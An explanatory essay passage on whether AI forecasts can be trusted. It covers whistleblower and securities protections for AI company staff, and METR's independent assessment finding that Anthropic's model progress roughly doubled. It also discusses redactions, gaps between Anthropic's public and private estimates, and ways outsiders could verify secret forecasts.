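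European Union rules cover more people but a narrower set of reports. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people, including contractors and job applicants, who report breaches of the AI Act. It does not cover reports of dangers that breach no rule. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report substantial and specific dangers from AI even if nobody had broken a law, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

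Securities law is more relevant to forecasts because it forbids companies to mislead investors. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a listed company may not punish an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is securities fraud. The Dodd–Frank Act also protects people at private companies such as OpenAI if they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and offers them a share of any large penalty. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop such reports. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had used its agreements in this way.

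A wrong forecast is not usually fraud. In a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share prospectus does not become a false statement just because it proves wrong. A stated opinion can still mislead if the company does not hold it or leaves out facts about its basis that investors would need to know. A separate law protects companies' forecasts from private lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings, but it does not cover initial public offerings. It therefore does not protect Anthropic's statement that AI better than the best human experts will become widely available "within a few years", although the Omnicare ruling still makes that statement hard to challenge as long as the company believes it.

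Four examples show where these American laws stop.

| What the employee reports | Likely protection |
|---|---|
| A model could help someone kill thousands, and managers are ignoring it | SB 53, if the employee works on such risks and tells the right person |
| The company told investors that a model had passed a test it failed | Sarbanes–Oxley at a listed company; Dodd–Frank if the report goes to the SEC |
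| Executives tell investors 2028 but privately expect 2035 | The same laws, if the date matters to investors |
| Executives sincerely expect 2028, and the employee expects 2035 | None of them |

In the last case, which is the ordinary one, an engineer honestly thinks the company's forecast date is wrong. She has no special protection for saying so, and a court would struggle to give her any because it would have to decide which disagreements about the future deserve protection.

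Employees can correct a date that is too late slightly more easily. If a company tells the public that dangerous capabilities are ten years away when its own tests suggest one year, an employee may be able to report the gap as a danger to the public. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A date that is too early is hard to describe as a catastrophic risk, so an employee who wants to correct one has to show that it misled an investor.

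In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay of nearly the same name, AI company staff published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The 1984 panel had worried that people expected too much of AI, whereas the staff worried that AI was advancing too fast, so their letter is evidence against forecasts that put transformative AI too late. Staff who own shares may gain when outsiders think their products are powerful, but they would probably lose money from a real slowdown, which makes their request for one more credible than a boast. The letter is still weak evidence for any particular year, since people can want a slower pace without knowing where the current one leads.

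### An arbiter for secret reasons

Letters like these don't let outsiders check the secret reasons behind a forecast. Jessica Taylor raised this problem in 2019 and suggested that people with such reasons could show them to a trusted arbiter, who would tell everyone else whether the reasons were good.

The closest anyone has come to this is METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, described in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. The staff time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

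Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and its own forecast of how a future model would score. METR also held about 15 interviews, on topics agreed beforehand, and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

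METR decided on its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could delete any non-public information from the published version, but METR could disclose any deletions and say whether a finding depended on the deleted material. These terms were better than those for a smaller METR review two weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that earlier review. Anthropic did not use the veto or delete anything, but if it had vetoed the review, readers would not have known that it existed.

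An arbiter also needs to be independent. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that if it criticised redactions, it could lose access to companies in future. That pressure is harder to remove than a conflict over one job, because any assessor who depends on companies for access has a reason to avoid displeasing them.

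Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, so the company was not suppressing a result. But outsiders still can't tell how Anthropic's spending compares with what it has said about safety.

### How firm the 1.9 is

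METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the measurement could include models never released to the public.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had hardly accelerated.

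This sensitivity makes sense for an index of this kind. It puts models and tests on a common scale, and a model's expected score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *x* is the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. A model has to gain about 1.65 units of ability to go from 50% to 84% on a test, and the same amount to go from 95% to 99%. When models are close to perfect scores, a few faulty questions can therefore look like a large change in ability. METR says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

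The estimate of acceleration depends on the past rate as much as the present one. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. In a hypothetical example, a company that now gains 19 points a year has sped up 1.9 times if it used to gain 10, but only 1.4 times if it actually used to gain 13.6. METR considered that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The first explanation would make 1.4 the better estimate, while under the second, 1.9 would still be possible.

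METR's overall judgement, about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, is based on more than this index. The team did not agree unanimously and said it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, so a forecaster who takes only "twice as fast" from a headline misses much of what METR reported. An event that was four years away at the old pace would be a little over three years away at 1.3 and 16 months away at 3.

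### How much of it is AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If AI makes progress *a* times as fast and everything else makes it *b* times as fast, the total acceleration is *a* × *b*. One natural way to read "80% of the acceleration" is that *a* equals the total raised to the power 0.8. The table shows how much *a* depends on the two inputs.

| Total acceleration | AI's factor if its share is 80% | AI's factor if its share is 50% |
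|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7, from which it reached its November date of 2027, corresponds to a doubling of speed with 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Neither number is firm. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share, and that one said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

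The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano similarly argue that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If those inputs alone had made progress 1.5 times as fast, AI would account for a factor of only 1.33 in a doubling of the pace. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but thinks that AI's share has grown since. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which rules out the most obvious rival explanation but not hiring or better data. METR's estimate for Anthropic deserves more weight than the economists' because METR had seen internal records that they presumably had not. It is still a guess, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

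Whether the acceleration comes from hiring or from AI matters for any date based on it. A company that speeds up by hiring has to hire ever faster to repeat the gain, and it will run out of good candidates or money. If AI is doing most of the work, each better model helps build the next, and the pace could rise further without new staff.

Anthropic staff reported the 12-fold productivity gain, which METR largely discounted, in informal Slack polls where they voted by adding emoji to a message. The figure was double the one they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier company claim of a fourfold gain. It suggests that, for a gain that large, Anthropic would have to be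 indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but getting four hours of work from every technical employee for each hour that passes. It considers such a gain very unlikely.

Even accurate votes would be compatible with METR's estimate. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work 12 times and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/12)

times as fast. That equals 2 when *f* is about 55%. With the same *f*, a sixfold gain would already have made the whole process 1.83 times as fast, and an infinite one would make it only 2.2 times as fast. The rest of the work soon sets the pace, for example waiting for a training run to finish. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to write, and now try far more of them. But somebody still has to run those experiments and decide what the results mean.

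METR found that AI was helping researchers more than replacing them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as new information arrived and was not confident in its conclusion.

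### The public and private estimates

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements in August 2026 with what it had written internally. In the public version of that month's Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

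According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

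The public sentence may still have been literally true. It compared research with AI to research without it, while METR's headline figure compares current progress with past progress. On METR's November numbers, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.74, which is less than two. A reader in August could have taken the sentence to mean that a doubling was some way off, when the overall pace had perhaps already doubled, and Anthropic could have prevented this by adding one sentence.

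The difference also matters for the company's safety policy, which sets thresholds at which Anthropic should treat the automation of its research as a growing risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said in a comment quoted by Zvi that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have also crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

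METR had disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning before, in its review of the same part of the February risk report. It found that the report's evidence did not establish that the risk was very low. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

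An arbiter is most useful in cases like this, because anyone can judge whether a company's conclusion sounds reasonable, but noticing how it counted a blank answer requires access to the survey. The February warning about partial automation also looks better in hindsight, because METR found partial automation in the autumn.

### The reply and what readers can check

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had reached them completely independently. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made the work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, which would make the danger worse.

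Some of the deleted material fits that description. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, forecasts and key intermediate measures. A rival that learned which bottleneck Anthropic had just overcome would know where to put its own researchers. The argument is weaker for totals, because learning that an algorithm has become three times as efficient shows a rival that the gain is possible but not how to achieve it.

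Because of the redactions, outsiders can check only some of METR's claims. They can test Anthropic's released models and see how quickly the scores have risen. They can also compare different curves using a chart in Epoch AI's April analysis of public measures. The reasoning models behind the acceleration that Epoch AI found began to appear in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they alone cannot explain a further doubling after October 2025.

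Outsiders cannot test the unreleased models, inspect the compute records or see why METR settled on 80%. METR says that much of the deleted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Publishing everything would have let people who expected a different answer look for mistakes, even though such ambiguous evidence would not have settled the matter.

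Zvi wants Congress to read METR's full report of about 100 pages, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Politicians with the full text could question the company under oath, though few of them could judge a dispute about benchmark scaling. A second technical assessor might be more useful, especially one that began by doubting METR's conclusion. If that assessor saw the same evidence and also arrived at about two, outsiders would have much better reason to believe the number.

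Anthropic could also let outsiders check its secret forecasts later. A cryptographic hash function turns a document into a short string of characters, and changing a single word of the document gives a different string. The company could publish the string for its forecast of a future model's scores now, and the forecast itself once the model is a year old and rivals can learn nothing from it. Anyone could then confirm that Anthropic had not altered the document. The document would need to include some random text so that nobody could work out the forecast early by testing guesses against the string. This would cost almost nothing, and it would show how well the forecasters predicted the scores, though not whether their reasons were sound.

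If Anthropic releases the three models it finished training between July and October, independent groups can run a simpler test of METR's own finding by measuring them. If the models score about where Anthropic's internal figures put them, the 1.9 figure will have passed its first outside check, although the 80% will still be a guess. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks, including where the company stands against its thresholds. Outsiders will learn most from that analysis if it contains numbers that METR had to leave out.
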